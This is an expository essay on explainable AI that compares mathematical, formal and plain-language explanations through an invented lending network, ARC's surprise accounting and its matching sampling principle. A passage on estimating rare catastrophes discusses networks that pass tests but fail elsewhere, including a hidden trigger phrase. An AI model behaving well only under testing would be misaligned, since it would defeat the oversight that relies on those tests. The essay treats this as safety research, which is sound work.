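# Does explaining an AI system require a simple account that people can grasp, or is a mathematical model enough?

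## What is being explained, and to whom

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field that tries to give people reasons for what automated systems do. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s ran on explicit rules, and researchers built versions that could put those rules into words, as Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) recount in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA. A neural network has no such rules. It is a long chain of multiplications and additions, with simple non-linear steps in between, and training adjusts its coefficients (the weights) until the outputs fit the data. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but people disagree about whether the weights, or any other mathematics, explain the system if nobody can put them into plain words.

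*Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer, 2020) reviews several definitions and finds that they overlap but that none is generally accepted in the field, so no definition settles the question. Some of the disagreement is also less deep than it looks, because people ask for explanations of different things.

### One lending system, three questions

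Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network. The network takes forty facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and years at the current address, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The bank lends if the number is at least 0.6. (The bank and its figures are invented for illustration.) Someone might ask:

- Why did the bank refuse this applicant?
- Why does the system approve 62% of applicants from the northern district and only 44% from the southern one?
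- What formula does the system compute?

The refused applicant wants a local explanation, an account of why a system gave a particular output for a particular input. One attempt at such an explanation is "You scored 0.52, and with a third less debt you would have scored 0.61." A later section discusses researchers' many methods for producing local explanations.

Like an error rate, the gap between the districts is a piece of aggregate behaviour, meaning a fact about many outputs taken together. A list of local explanations, one for each refusal, does not obviously explain it. The gap seems to call for a global explanation, an account of how the system behaves over its whole range of inputs. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an essay on the OECD's AI site that gives its authors' own views, calls global explanations essential for evaluating fairness and compliance with regulation.

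The question about the formula has a complete and exact answer, which is the file of weights together with the order of operations.

A bank that cannot make sense of its network may build a second, simpler model to imitate it, such as a tree of a dozen yes-or-no questions. The second model is called a surrogate model, and its fidelity is how closely it matches what the real system does. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, point out that such an explanation inherently differs from the way the system operates, so a user has to wonder whether it conceals something important. They propose making explanations interactive, so that users can keep asking for detail until they are satisfied.

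A single fidelity figure will not settle that worry. Suppose the tree agrees with the network on 9,400 of 10,000 past applicants, a fidelity of 94%. The 10,000 include 1,000 applicants from the southern district, of whom the network approved 440. If 200 of the 600 disagreements are southerners whom the network refused and the tree approves, and the other disagreements cancel out, then the tree approves 640 of the 1,000 southerners. Someone who studied only the tree would wrongly conclude that the south does slightly better than the north, even though the tree matches most of the network's individual decisions.

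### What the formula leaves out

Why doesn't the exact formula answer the question about the districts? Write f(x) for the score of an applicant x. The gap is

P(f(x) ≥ 0.6, for x from the north) − P(f(x) ≥ 0.6, for x from the south) = 0.62 − 0.44 = 0.18.

The weights supply f. They do not supply the two populations, which are facts about who lives in each district and who applies for loans. Install the same network in another town and the gap will be different. An ARC researcher makes the same point about chatbots in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*: nobody can deduce from a model how often people ask for homework help and how often for relationship advice, so somebody has to measure it. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI safety.)

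If the bank had complete records for both districts, it could run every application through the network and confirm that the gap is 18 points, but it still wouldn't know why the gap exists. Perhaps the network marks people down for short stays at an address, and southern tenants move often. Or perhaps thirty small effects combine, none of which has a name. Either explanation would fit the same gap. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes this as the difference between estimating a figure from sampled outputs, which shows only that some reason exists, and deducing the figure from the network's structure, which requires finding the reason.

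It is tempting to think that the reason must be easy to extract once every weight is on the table. The best evidence against this comes from a very small network. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny models, one of which reads ten numbers in sequence and reports the position of the second largest. The whole system fits on two lines:

h ← ReLU(A·h + B·x), once for each number x
output = C·h

Here h is a list of 16 values that starts at zero, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The tables A, B and C hold 256, 16 and 160 weights, 432 in all. The model is right 95.3% of the time, and ARC wanted to know why. Its researchers worked out roughly what five of the 16 internal values do (one of them tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest). Most of the other eleven were too densely connected to interpret in the same way, and ARC could not use its findings to calculate the 95.3%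 from the weights as efficiently as it could be measured by testing the model on random inputs. ARC succeeded with a related model that has ten weights, deducing an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one.

ARC had the formula, and its standard here is strict. Someone with a looser standard might say that knowing five of the 16 values is already a decent partial explanation.

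A capable AI system cannot yet fully explain a network from its weights either. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the language model Astra received about seventeen thousand weights as a bare list, with no tools and no way to run the network, and had to describe the simple game that the network implemented. Astra reliably recovered the layout of the games but missed mechanics, such as which action whacks a mole. The paper concludes that weight reading is, for now, only a useful first look at a small network.

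Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe the same situation for large networks from the practitioner's side. They write that the full set of weights gives them a complete description, yet neither they nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how the processing works. By contrast, the code that trains the network can run to fewer than 100 lines, and they teach it to students without trouble. The bank could similarly explain how its network came to have its formula by describing the training procedure and the past loans used in it. That would be useful, but it would not explain the 18 points.

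### Opaque, interpretable, comprehensible

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, made an early version of the distinction that divides this debate. They searched a decade of conference papers from four research communities for words such as "explain" and looked at the words nearby. The search was shallow, as they acknowledge, but it suggested that researchers sometimes use these words for probing a system's mechanism and sometimes for relating an explanation to a particular input. They used this finding to define three classes.

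The user of an opaque system cannot see how it turns inputs into outputs. The bank's network would be opaque to the bank itself if a vendor had licensed it as closed software.

A system is interpretable if the user can see, study and understand how its mathematics maps inputs to outputs. A regression model qualifies because the user can compare the weights on income and debt to see which counts for more. Doran and colleagues think deep neural networks are unlikely to be interpretable by most users, so publishing the weights of the bank's network would not be enough to make it interpretable for many people.

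A comprehensible system produces symbols along with its output, usually words or pictures, that let the user work out how the input relates to the output. If a letter refusing credit lists "high debt, short credit history", the system is to some degree comprehensible.

The classes do not form a single scale. A system that prints helpful words while its mechanism stays hidden is both comprehensible and opaque, while a regression can be open to analysis yet print nothing that an applicant could use. Doran and colleagues also argue that both kinds of system leave the explaining to the user, and that two analysts with different background knowledge may infer different reasons for the same decision. They propose adding a reasoning component that combines the symbols with stored knowledge of the domain and produces the explanation itself.

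### Who is asking

Doran and colleagues illustrate the need for both kinds of system with a doctor. She tells a patient about a few high-level indicators from the tests, and she can outline for colleagues the technical reasoning that leads from symptoms and results to the diagnosis. Neither explanation would suit the other listener, though the diagnosis is the same. The lending system has at least four kinds of listener, who differ in what they have to do next.

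A developer has to find and fix faults. Weld and Bansal retell the well-known case of a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia and had learned that a history of asthma lowers that risk, probably because asthma patients typically receive early, aggressive treatment. The model was a sum of separate terms, so a specialist could plot each one, see the error and set the asthma term to zero. A developer can work with graphs, code or equations if they show which part needs changing.

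An auditor, whether inside the bank or at a regulator, has to establish facts about the system as a whole, such as the 18-point gap, and defend them to others. A surrogate that is faithful on average but wrong about the south would mislead the auditor.

The loan officer, a professional user, sees a score on the screen and must decide whether to follow it. Knowing when the system tends to go wrong helps with that decision. People in this position often have to answer to others as well. Mueller and colleagues note that decision makers can justify the results of a simple model, such as logistic regression, to executives, shareholders and regulators, but can no longer do so with deep networks.

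The applicant may want to contest the refusal or do better next time, and so needs a verbal account, an explanation in ordinary language that a person can follow without doing the calculation. Some places also have laws about this, which a later section covers.

These people often ask different questions in the same words. Weld and Bansal cite psychological research which finds that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, usually without stating the alternative. The applicant means "rather than approved", while the auditor means "rather than at the northern rate". Weld and Bansal conclude that the ideal explanation will differ from person to person, and see a central tension between concision and accuracy.

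Some complaints about automated decisions are not about understanding. Mueller and colleagues report that the computer scientist Ed Felten distinguishes four kinds of complaint. An algorithm may be confidential; it may be too complex for a layperson; it may use defensible information and still reach unreasonable results; or people may understand how it works and want to know how it fits with law or morality. Publishing the bank's formula would end the confidentiality, but the argument over mathematical and verbal explanation is mostly about complexity.

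### What people mean by "a mathematical model is enough"

The sentence has at least three readings, and critics who refute one of them often believe that they have refuted the others.

None of the four positions in this debate treats an AI system's own equations as its explanation. That would be the most literal way to hold that a mathematical model is enough, and anyone with the weights would already have the full explanation. Emmert-Streib and colleagues, who are sympathetic to mathematical explanation, class an AI system as an instrument for analysing data, not as a theory. ARC regards the weights as what needs explaining.

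A more serious reading requires a separate mathematical theory of the behaviour, like those in physics. Such a theory makes predictions that experiments can refute, and its explanations are formulas that ordinary language may capture only imperfectly. For the bank, it might be a tested equation that predicts a district's approval rate from its residents' incomes, debts and tenancies. Emmert-Streib and colleagues argue for this reading as part of the view that a precise, tested model needs no explanation in plain words.

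ARC takes the remaining view, that a formal explanation is enough if a machine can check it. A formal explanation is one written in mathematics or code and judged by a calculation, whether or not a person can follow it. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC allows that it may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because an algorithm will use it to compute the quantity of interest. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* adds that with a formal definition of explanation and a verifier, finding explanations becomes a search problem. ARC does not require the check to be a proof. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, and instead accepts best estimates that can be revised, with a numerical score for their quality.

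The last two readings differ in who ends up understanding. A theory like those of physics still has specialists who, after years of training, can derive results from it and interpret them. ARC's explanations may have no human reader at all, which is why they fit none of the classes in Doran, Schulz and Besold's scheme, since every class depends on what a user can see or work out.

The four positions are these:

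1. A precise mathematical model that has survived testing explains a system's behaviour, and nobody needs to translate it into plain words.
2. An explanation can be a formal object that no person can read, provided that a calculation can use it and measure how good it is.
3. Nothing has been explained until a person can grasp why the behaviour occurs, a view to which Lillicrap and Kording come close when they call compactness necessary, at least so far, for meaningful understanding.
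4. The right aim is a simple account that its makers know to be incomplete, fitted to the person who has to use it, much as Doran and colleagues allow their doctor to leave out details that would worry the patient and have no bearing on the treatment.

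## The view that a precise, tested model needs no account in plain words

Emmert-Streib and colleagues regard most descriptions of explainable AI as wishful thinking, because they list what an explainable system should offer, such as fairness, trustworthiness and privacy awareness, without deriving the list from any higher principle. To find out what even a perfect explainable AI could deliver, Emmert-Streib and colleagues look at the best explanations science has produced.

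### From quantum mechanics to a theory of cancer

In physics, a theory is a mathematical framework built on a few axioms. Emmert-Streib and colleagues consider general relativity and quantum electrodynamics the best examples because physicists have tested them stringently. Such a theory answers every question within its scope and explains the answers, but only in formulas. Physicists then put these formulas into words as well as they can.

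Quantum mechanics shows how hard it can be to put a mathematical model into plain words. If an electron might be found in either of two places, the theory gives each place a number, called an amplitude, whose squared size is the probability of finding the electron there. Amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 give probabilities of 36% and 64%. Physicists agree on this arithmetic but not on what the electron was doing before it was measured. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the most popular one, it had no definite position until then. In the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes occur, in separate branches of the world. Emmert-Streib and colleagues see this disagreement as a hint that no natural language can fully capture the mathematics.

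They see no reason to expect simpler theories outside physics, in fields such as medicine, industry and human behaviour, where nearly all applications of AI lie. A theory of cancer as good as the theories of physics would be highly mathematical, and only specialists, whom they call "theoretical cancer mathematicians", could derive statements from it and interpret them. An ordinary doctor would find it opaque. They consider this natural and unavoidable, and expect managers and general practitioners to find a perfect explainable AI just as hard to follow.

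The quantum example is weaker than it seems, because physicists do have verbal accounts that fit the formulas, though they cannot agree on one. Extending the argument from physics to biology is also doubtful, because a complicated subject can have a simple theory at some level. Natural selection can be stated in a short paragraph and explains a great deal, though it rarely predicts a number. Emmert-Streib and colleagues could reply that this disqualifies it as a theory in the physicist's sense, but then the claim that the best theories are mathematical is partly true by definition. They are still right that a well-tested theory can explain things even if it is hard to put into words.

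### The nuclear power plant

Emmert-Streib and colleagues conclude that an AI system may need no explanation in natural language as long as its error on new cases (its generalisation error) stays below an acceptable level. They compare this with nuclear power, where plants have operated for decades even though the officials and politicians who govern the industry cannot follow the physics of a reactor. They suggest that medicine could adopt a similar policy for deep learning.

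The comparison leaves out the experts whose understanding the officials rely on. A minister may not know what happens when a reactor loses coolant, but a reactor physicist does, and can calculate the course of an accident that has never happened. The bank in the lending example has no such expert to rely on, because the people who trained its network cannot say why it approves fewer southerners.

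An error rate also describes only cases like those in the test. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a protective factor could have scored well on past records. The danger would have appeared once a hospital used the model to decide who needed early, aggressive care. (Whether a good track record can justify trust anyway is the subject of a later section.)

Emmert-Streib and colleagues prefer a decision tree to an opaque neural network if the tree solves the problem satisfactorily. Where a network does better, they want the difference measured in risk and utility as well as prediction errors, so that people can understand the comparison even if they cannot understand the network. The bank's directors, for example, could compare the bad loans and mistaken refusals each model produces.

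### An instrument is not a theory

Emmert-Streib and colleagues considerably weaken the analogy with physics by classing an AI system as an instrument rather than a theory. They distinguish statistical models that give a causal explanation of how the data arose, such as causal Bayesian networks (diagrams of causes with probabilities attached), from models that only forecast, such as random forests, which pool the answers of many decision trees. The bank's network is of the second kind. The formulas of physics need no translation into plain words because they already explain something, and nobody has shown that the network's formula does.

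They would probably accept this, since they use the point to lower expectations further. If even a perfect theory would be hard to put into plain words, a model fitted to a limited sample of data will explain even less. But a physicist has an explanation that is hard to put into plain words, while the bank has no explanation, so it could not use the difficulty of quantum mechanics as an excuse to a refused applicant.

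Another problem with the cancer example is that a theory of cancer explains the disease, whereas people who ask for explainable AI usually want to know why the system behaves as it does. A doctor with a complete theory of tumours might still not know why a network flagged a particular scan.

### Is opacity the real obstacle?

Some philosophers think the demand for interpretability is misdirected. Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that people can achieve the aims behind it in other ways. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that a medical model's opacity is a problem insofar as it may keep the model from working reliably beyond the data it was built on, or keep clinicians from making good decisions with it.

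Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that scientists can use an opaque model to understand the world. She attributes the limits on this understanding to "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is meant to describe.

Her example of a simple model is Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation. Two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, although no coin needs a majority of its own kind to stay where it is. Anyone can follow the rules, yet for years the model showed only how segregation might arise. It began to explain real cities only after researchers found some limited evidence that a preference for having some neighbours of one's own kind influences where people live,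 although the model had been just as simple before.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque.

- One network classifies photographs of moles, and its makers claimed that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is evidence of melanoma, so the link is strong, at least for the mostly white skin in the training data.
- Deep Patient, trained on the records of more than 700,000 people, predicts 78 medical problems. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, probably because doctors screen for it at routine check-ups. Sullivan infers that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, so the link is weaker.
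- A third network guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it could tell which was which 91% of the time (83% for women). Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. Sullivan replies that the network was using grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, among other things, and that these reveal nothing about hormones.

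She concludes that opacity cannot account for the difference in what people learn from the three.

The comparison shows that evidence about the world matters, but not that understanding the network is unimportant. To discover that a network relies on grooming, someone has to find out what it responds to, and that finding partly explains the network.

Sullivan also points out that a climate scientist need not know which procedure a computer uses to calculate a factorial. But the scientist knows what a factorial is, and so knows what any correct procedure must return. For melanoma there is no such definition, only a large set of labelled photographs. Sullivan accepts that understanding would suffer if people knew only a model's inputs and outputs, but replies that modellers also know how they trained the network and can use indirect tests, such as maps of the image regions that most affected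 the output.

Her argument is about understanding the world through a model. She grants that hidden workings can prevent people from understanding the model itself, which the bank's auditor needs to understand.

### Explanation as compression

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, describes an explanation as a translation from the language of computation into the language of practice, and also as a lossy compression. Anything short of a full list of the weights and internal values leaves something out. People can absorb only so much detail before it overwhelms them. If the explanation stays the same size while the network grows, it has to omit more and more.

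The training data is no easier to survey. Sarkar estimates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to get through the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

He concludes that efforts to explain AI are probably trying to keep up with its growing complexity and may never succeed, but that this is less of a problem than it seems. Useful models usually come before their explanations, and many uses of AI involve low stakes. Studies of media recommendations and search autocompletion found that people rarely wanted an explanation in daily use. Astronomers once predicted the planets' positions very accurately using epicycles, circles moving on circles around a stationary Earth. They also had a satisfying account of why this worked, but it was false. The example supports the case for tested models because it shows that an account people can grasp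 may still be wrong.

The compression argument is less secure, because the number of parts in a system is a poor guide to how much relevant detail an explanation must lose. A roomful of air has far more molecules than a litre of air, but temperature and pressure describe both equally well. Sarkar himself notes that the Navier–Stokes equations describe many aspects of fluid flow without representing individual particles. A short account of a larger network must leave out more detail, but that detail may not matter for the question asked.

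Sarkar also does not think mathematics makes an explanation neutral. Someone has to choose the mathematical definition of an explanation, and he considers that choice political.

### Physicists understand more than their formulas

One objection to the whole analogy is that physicists do have a qualitative grasp of their equations. The flow of water through a pipe is a good example. Calculating the path of a turbulent fluid is extremely difficult, but a single number indicates whether the flow will be turbulent at all:

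Reynolds number = density × speed × pipe diameter ÷ viscosity

Water moving at 5 centimetres a second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide has a Reynolds number of about 1,000, and the flow is smooth. At 50 centimetres a second, the number is about 10,000 and the flow is normally turbulent. Without solving the equations of motion, a physicist can tell a plumber that faster flow and wider pipes make turbulence more likely, and that thicker liquids make it less likely.

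In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) use the Reynolds number to illustrate the kind of insight they want into neural networks. The theory they expect, which they call learning mechanics, would make exact quantitative statements and also be intuitive. They write that, like physics, it should strive for "simple insight over technical complexity". The researchers most committed to a physics of neural networks therefore treat intuition as part of the goal. Some philosophers go further and hold that understanding requires this sort of grasp, as the section on human understanding explains.

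Quantum mechanics supports the objection too. Physicists who disagree about its interpretation all know that confining an electron to a smaller space raises its lowest possible energy. They can predict this without a calculation and state it in one sentence.

Defenders of the formula can reply that people gain this grasp through years of working with the mathematics, and correct it by the mathematics when the two conflict. The imagined cancer specialists would have it, but the ordinary doctor would not. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands that everyone be able to understand every explanation. But it makes the position more modest, because the theory now has readers who can see what follows from it and explain some of that in words. If the bank had a tested equation for approval rates, its analysts could probably tell the auditor whether short tenancies were lowering the southern rate.

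### Accurate predictions without a law

The other objection is that a trained network may be precise and well tested yet contain nothing like a physical law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planetary orbits. They trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predicted positions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error).

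They then trained the network further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Each of the five samples gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. When the researchers repeated this with a model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

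The experiment shows how the network extrapolates after further training, so it does not rule out a compact rule somewhere in the original weights. Vafa and colleagues also cite earlier work that did recover Newton's law of gravitation from a different kind of network, one with his laws of motion built in. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, investigates why the transformer failed, which it describes as still unclear.

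Even so, the result is a problem for the view that a precise, tested model is enough. The transformer was a precise, tested model of orbits, but few people would say that it explained them. A low error on familiar cases is a much weaker achievement than what Emmert-Streib and colleagues mean when they say that a theory answers every question within its scope. Newton's law comes closer, because it can be applied to questions that Newton never tested.

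Lillicrap and Kording give a reason why trained networks might lack compact laws of this kind. A few variables can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and their behavior depends only on the recent past. In a brain, each cell may be unique and may be affected by events as far back as the animal's birth, so they warn that the analogy with physics may mislead neuroscientists. The weights of a trained network are not interchangeable either, since randomly shuffling them would normally ruin the network. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, likewise notes that machine-learning models are driven by data, whereas traditional scientific models start from a theory or hypothesis.

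Emmert-Streib and colleagues can answer that they never called the weights a theory, and Simon and colleagues argue that pieces of a separate theory are emerging. One piece concerns two settings that engineers choose before training. The batch size is the number of examples the network processes before each adjustment of its weights, and the learning rate scales the adjustment. With a common training method, doubling both and halving the number of adjustments often barely changes the course of training. Researchers have derived this rule from a mathematical model of training.

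The rule is precise, experiments can refute it, and it is also easy to state in words. But it applies to the training of many networks, while the bank's 18-point gap comes from one network, one set of past loans and two districts. Simon and colleagues say that their theory should not try to describe everything. Nobody yet has a tested theory that explains the bank's gap, in formulas or in words.

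## The view that an explanation can be formal and unreadable

ARC wants an explanation of one particular network rather than a law that covers many, and it expects a machine to read the explanation. Paul Christiano (2026) calls a current language model "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic" in *Returning to ARC*, the post announcing his return as the group's executive director.

ARC does not require the missing explanation to be simple. It believes that networks generally consist of mathematical structures far too complex for a person to understand in full. Most research on the inner workings of networks therefore aims for a partial understanding that people can have, whereas ARC wants a full understanding that an algorithm can use. ARC's goal is less ambitious in one respect, because ARC expects that finding an explanation people can comprehend is significantly harder than finding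 any explanation at all.

### Estimating what almost never happens

ARC wants such explanations because some failures would be disastrous but are too rare to turn up in testing. Suppose a second program, a detector, examines every output of an AI system and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The detector's average over all inputs is the probability of a catastrophe. If developers could calculate that average with little computation, they could search for the kinds of input that raise it and train the system to lower the average.

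Developers usually estimate an average by running the system on random inputs and counting how often an outcome occurs. If a catastrophe happens on one in a billion inputs, a million tests will almost certainly show none, and the developers will learn only that the probability is small.

ARC uses a simple example to show how knowledge of a system's structure could help. Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that someone has worked out from the structure of the system that the three are independent. Then the probability of a catastrophe is

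10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Random testing would need roughly 10¹⁸ inputs to find this figure. Someone who knows the structure needs about 3 million, a million for each of the three conditions.

Multiplying the three probabilities works only if the conditions are independent. Suppose one input in ten million contains a phrase that triggers all three. Each condition could still hold for one input in a million, but the probability of a catastrophe would be at least 10⁻⁷, a hundred billion times the estimate. Three million random inputs would probably not include the phrase. ARC therefore needs explanations that capture a network's structure thoroughly, including any connection like this one.

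### Deducing a figure instead of extrapolating it

ARC uses the term "mechanistic estimate" for a figure deduced from a network's structure. Suppose a network reads 20 bits, so that it has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible inputs. A rough analysis of its structure suggests that its average output is 0, but it returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs that someone tests. A pollster would extrapolate from this sample and estimate an average of 1. ARC thinks a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because only a hundred inputs have been checked and the structural analysis gives no reason to expect the same output from the others. ARC believes that if the network does return 1 on every input, there is a short explanation for this, and the estimator may return 1 once it has that explanation.

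For most purposes, this would be a perverse way to estimate averages. It makes more sense for a system that might behave well in every test and badly elsewhere, because an estimator of this kind never treats good behaviour on some inputs as evidence about the rest. An ARC researcher admits that the group has no clear definition of "mechanistic". His working definition is a ban on assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, in the whole network or in any part of it.

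### Why ARC does not ask for proofs

A proof would be the most reliable kind of formal explanation, and ARC supported a project that tested how much proofs can achieve. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer on a simple algorithmic task and wrote several proofs that each gave a lower bound on its accuracy.

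ARC is most interested in the trade-off between the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, which is how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy. The longest proof checks every possible input and gives the best possible bound. The shortest shows only that the network is at least 0% accurate, which is true of any network. Between these extremes, a proof that uses the network's structure can guarantee a higher accuracy in the same number of steps, or the same accuracy in fewer. ARC thinks this clearly demonstrates that shorter proofs better explain why the network is accurate, much as mathematicians often feel that a short proof offers more insight.

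ARC nevertheless thinks proofs are too strict for large networks, because a proof has to allow for every way the parts might interact, including ways that are irrelevant to the behaviour being explained. Suppose the bank's network has thirty minor interactions, each of which can move an applicant's score up or down by 0.01. A proof must allow for all thirty pushing the same way, which would shift the score by 0.30, far too much when the cut-off is 0.6. If the interactions are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the typical shift is only about 0.01 × √30, or 0.055. But the prover would have to show that they are unrelated, and it is notoriously hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nearly everyone expects it.

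ARC's alternative, which it calls a heuristic explanation, is to assume that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, make a best guess on that basis, and revise the guess if more structure is found. For π, this means treating the digits as random and guessing one in ten. Gabriel Wu, working with ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for the same small transformer that Gross and colleagues had studied. By approximating the minor interactions instead of assuming the worst about them, he got estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees. But his estimates are not certain, and can be too high or too low.

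### Counting surprises

If an explanation need not be a proof and nobody has to understand it, something else has to separate good explanations from bad ones. ARC proposes a score called surprise accounting, which it measures in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The score has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

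The explanation incurs a penalty of one bit for every yes-or-no fact it relies on that could easily have been otherwise. Without this penalty, anyone could "explain" a behaviour by listing every instance of it.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections, and a final OR gate joins the two halves. The arrangement looks random, yet the circuit seems to return TRUE whatever the inputs, and the task is to explain why.

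Eight inputs allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Without an explanation, the circuit might as well have tossed a coin for each of them:

0 + 256 = 256 bits.

A first explanation is that the last gate is an OR and not an AND, which costs 1 bit to point out. An OR gate returns TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE is less surprising than before:

1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.

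The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each of the 15 connections in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In the other seven, both have one or neither does. Pointing this out costs 15 bits, which brings the explanation to 16. The pattern makes the halves tend to disagree. The correlation between corresponding connections starts at −1 and, if the AND and OR gates are random, roughly halves with each layer, reaching −0.125 at the last gate. An OR gate returns FALSE only when both of its inputs are FALSE, and the tendency to disagree makes that rarer. The chance of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, so the total is

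16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits.

This step has gained almost nothing, but it prepares the way for the last one. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Pointing out these seven pairs costs 7 more bits. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half turns out to be the exact negation of the top half. Anything joined by OR to its own negation is TRUE, and no surprise remains:

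23 + 0 = 23 bits.

ARC can be fairly sure that no better explanation exists because it built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then copying and negating it. More generally, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

### What does the sentence add?

The final explanation also fits into one sentence: the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. This sentence adds no bits of information, because it is true only if the same 23 facts hold. Someone who hears it without checking the gates is trusting that those facts hold.

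The sentence does help a person see further consequences without calculating them. Anyone who understands it can tell that a circuit with a thousand inputs, built the same way, would also always return TRUE, and that swapping a single gate could make it sometimes return FALSE. A program could reach the same conclusions from the list of gates, and for ARC's purposes that would be enough.

The score also shows how much a sentence leaves unexplained. "The last gate is an OR, and OR gates usually return TRUE" is short, correct and easy to grasp, and it might well satisfy a listener, but it leaves 106 of the original 256 bits unexplained. Sentences about real AI systems rarely come with such a figure.

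ARC does not expect every behaviour to have a neat sentence. If the circuit had scrambled its inputs as a cryptographic function does, the best explanation would treat its outputs as random. If a network has memorised a list of facts, the list itself is a good enough explanation, provided that no other has a lower total surprise. (A later section asks how often a complex system has a short and accurate description.)

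### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, ARC has focused on whether an explanation lets an estimator do at least as well as random sampling. This standard is easier to test than surprise accounting. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that, given the weights and a suitable explanation, estimates the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with about the same amount of computing.

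To put this in symbols, write θ for the weights, π for the explanation and G for the estimator. The network's output M(c, x) depends on a context c, which sets the question, and on a random input x. For a given context, m(c) is the true average of the output over x, and v(c) is its variance. The tolerance ε determines the budget: the estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network. The principle states that for every θ there is a π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε

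mean over c of [G(θ, π, c, ε) − m(c)]² ≤ ε² × mean over c of v(c).

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. If ε = 0.01, the budget is 10,000 runs. If the bank estimated a true approval rate of 44% from a random sample of 10,000 applicants, its typical error would be about half a percentage point. A mechanistic estimator would have to do at least as well.

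ARC's first version had no context c, so an "explanation" could have satisfied it by simply containing the answer. Including c prevents this. In the bank example, c might stand for a district. A π that only recorded 44% for the south would be useless for the next district, so π has to contain something about how the network works.

ARC believes the principle because it thinks a figure that chance cannot account for must have a cause in the structure. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits returns 1 for 49% of its inputs, while a rough analysis predicts 50%, and the gap is too large to be an accident. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation then needs only the fact that the other 90 bits do not matter, and the estimator can check the 1,024 cases. ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks may contain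 little structure to exploit. It hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which contain a lot of structure.

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC also has a stronger version of the principle. In that version, a second algorithm monitors the training and builds π as the network develops, using an amount of computation comparable to that of the training itself.

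### From ten weights to 432

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, shows roughly how far these methods get with trained networks. The collection's smallest models have fewer than ten weights and its largest has 1,408.

The ten-weight model mentioned earlier reads two numbers and reports which is the second largest. ARC found that the possible pairs of numbers fall into six regions, in each of which the model compares the two numbers after multiplying each by a constant. The explanation costs

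- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of four of them is larger than 1 in size,
- 4 bits for which constant is larger in each of four regions,
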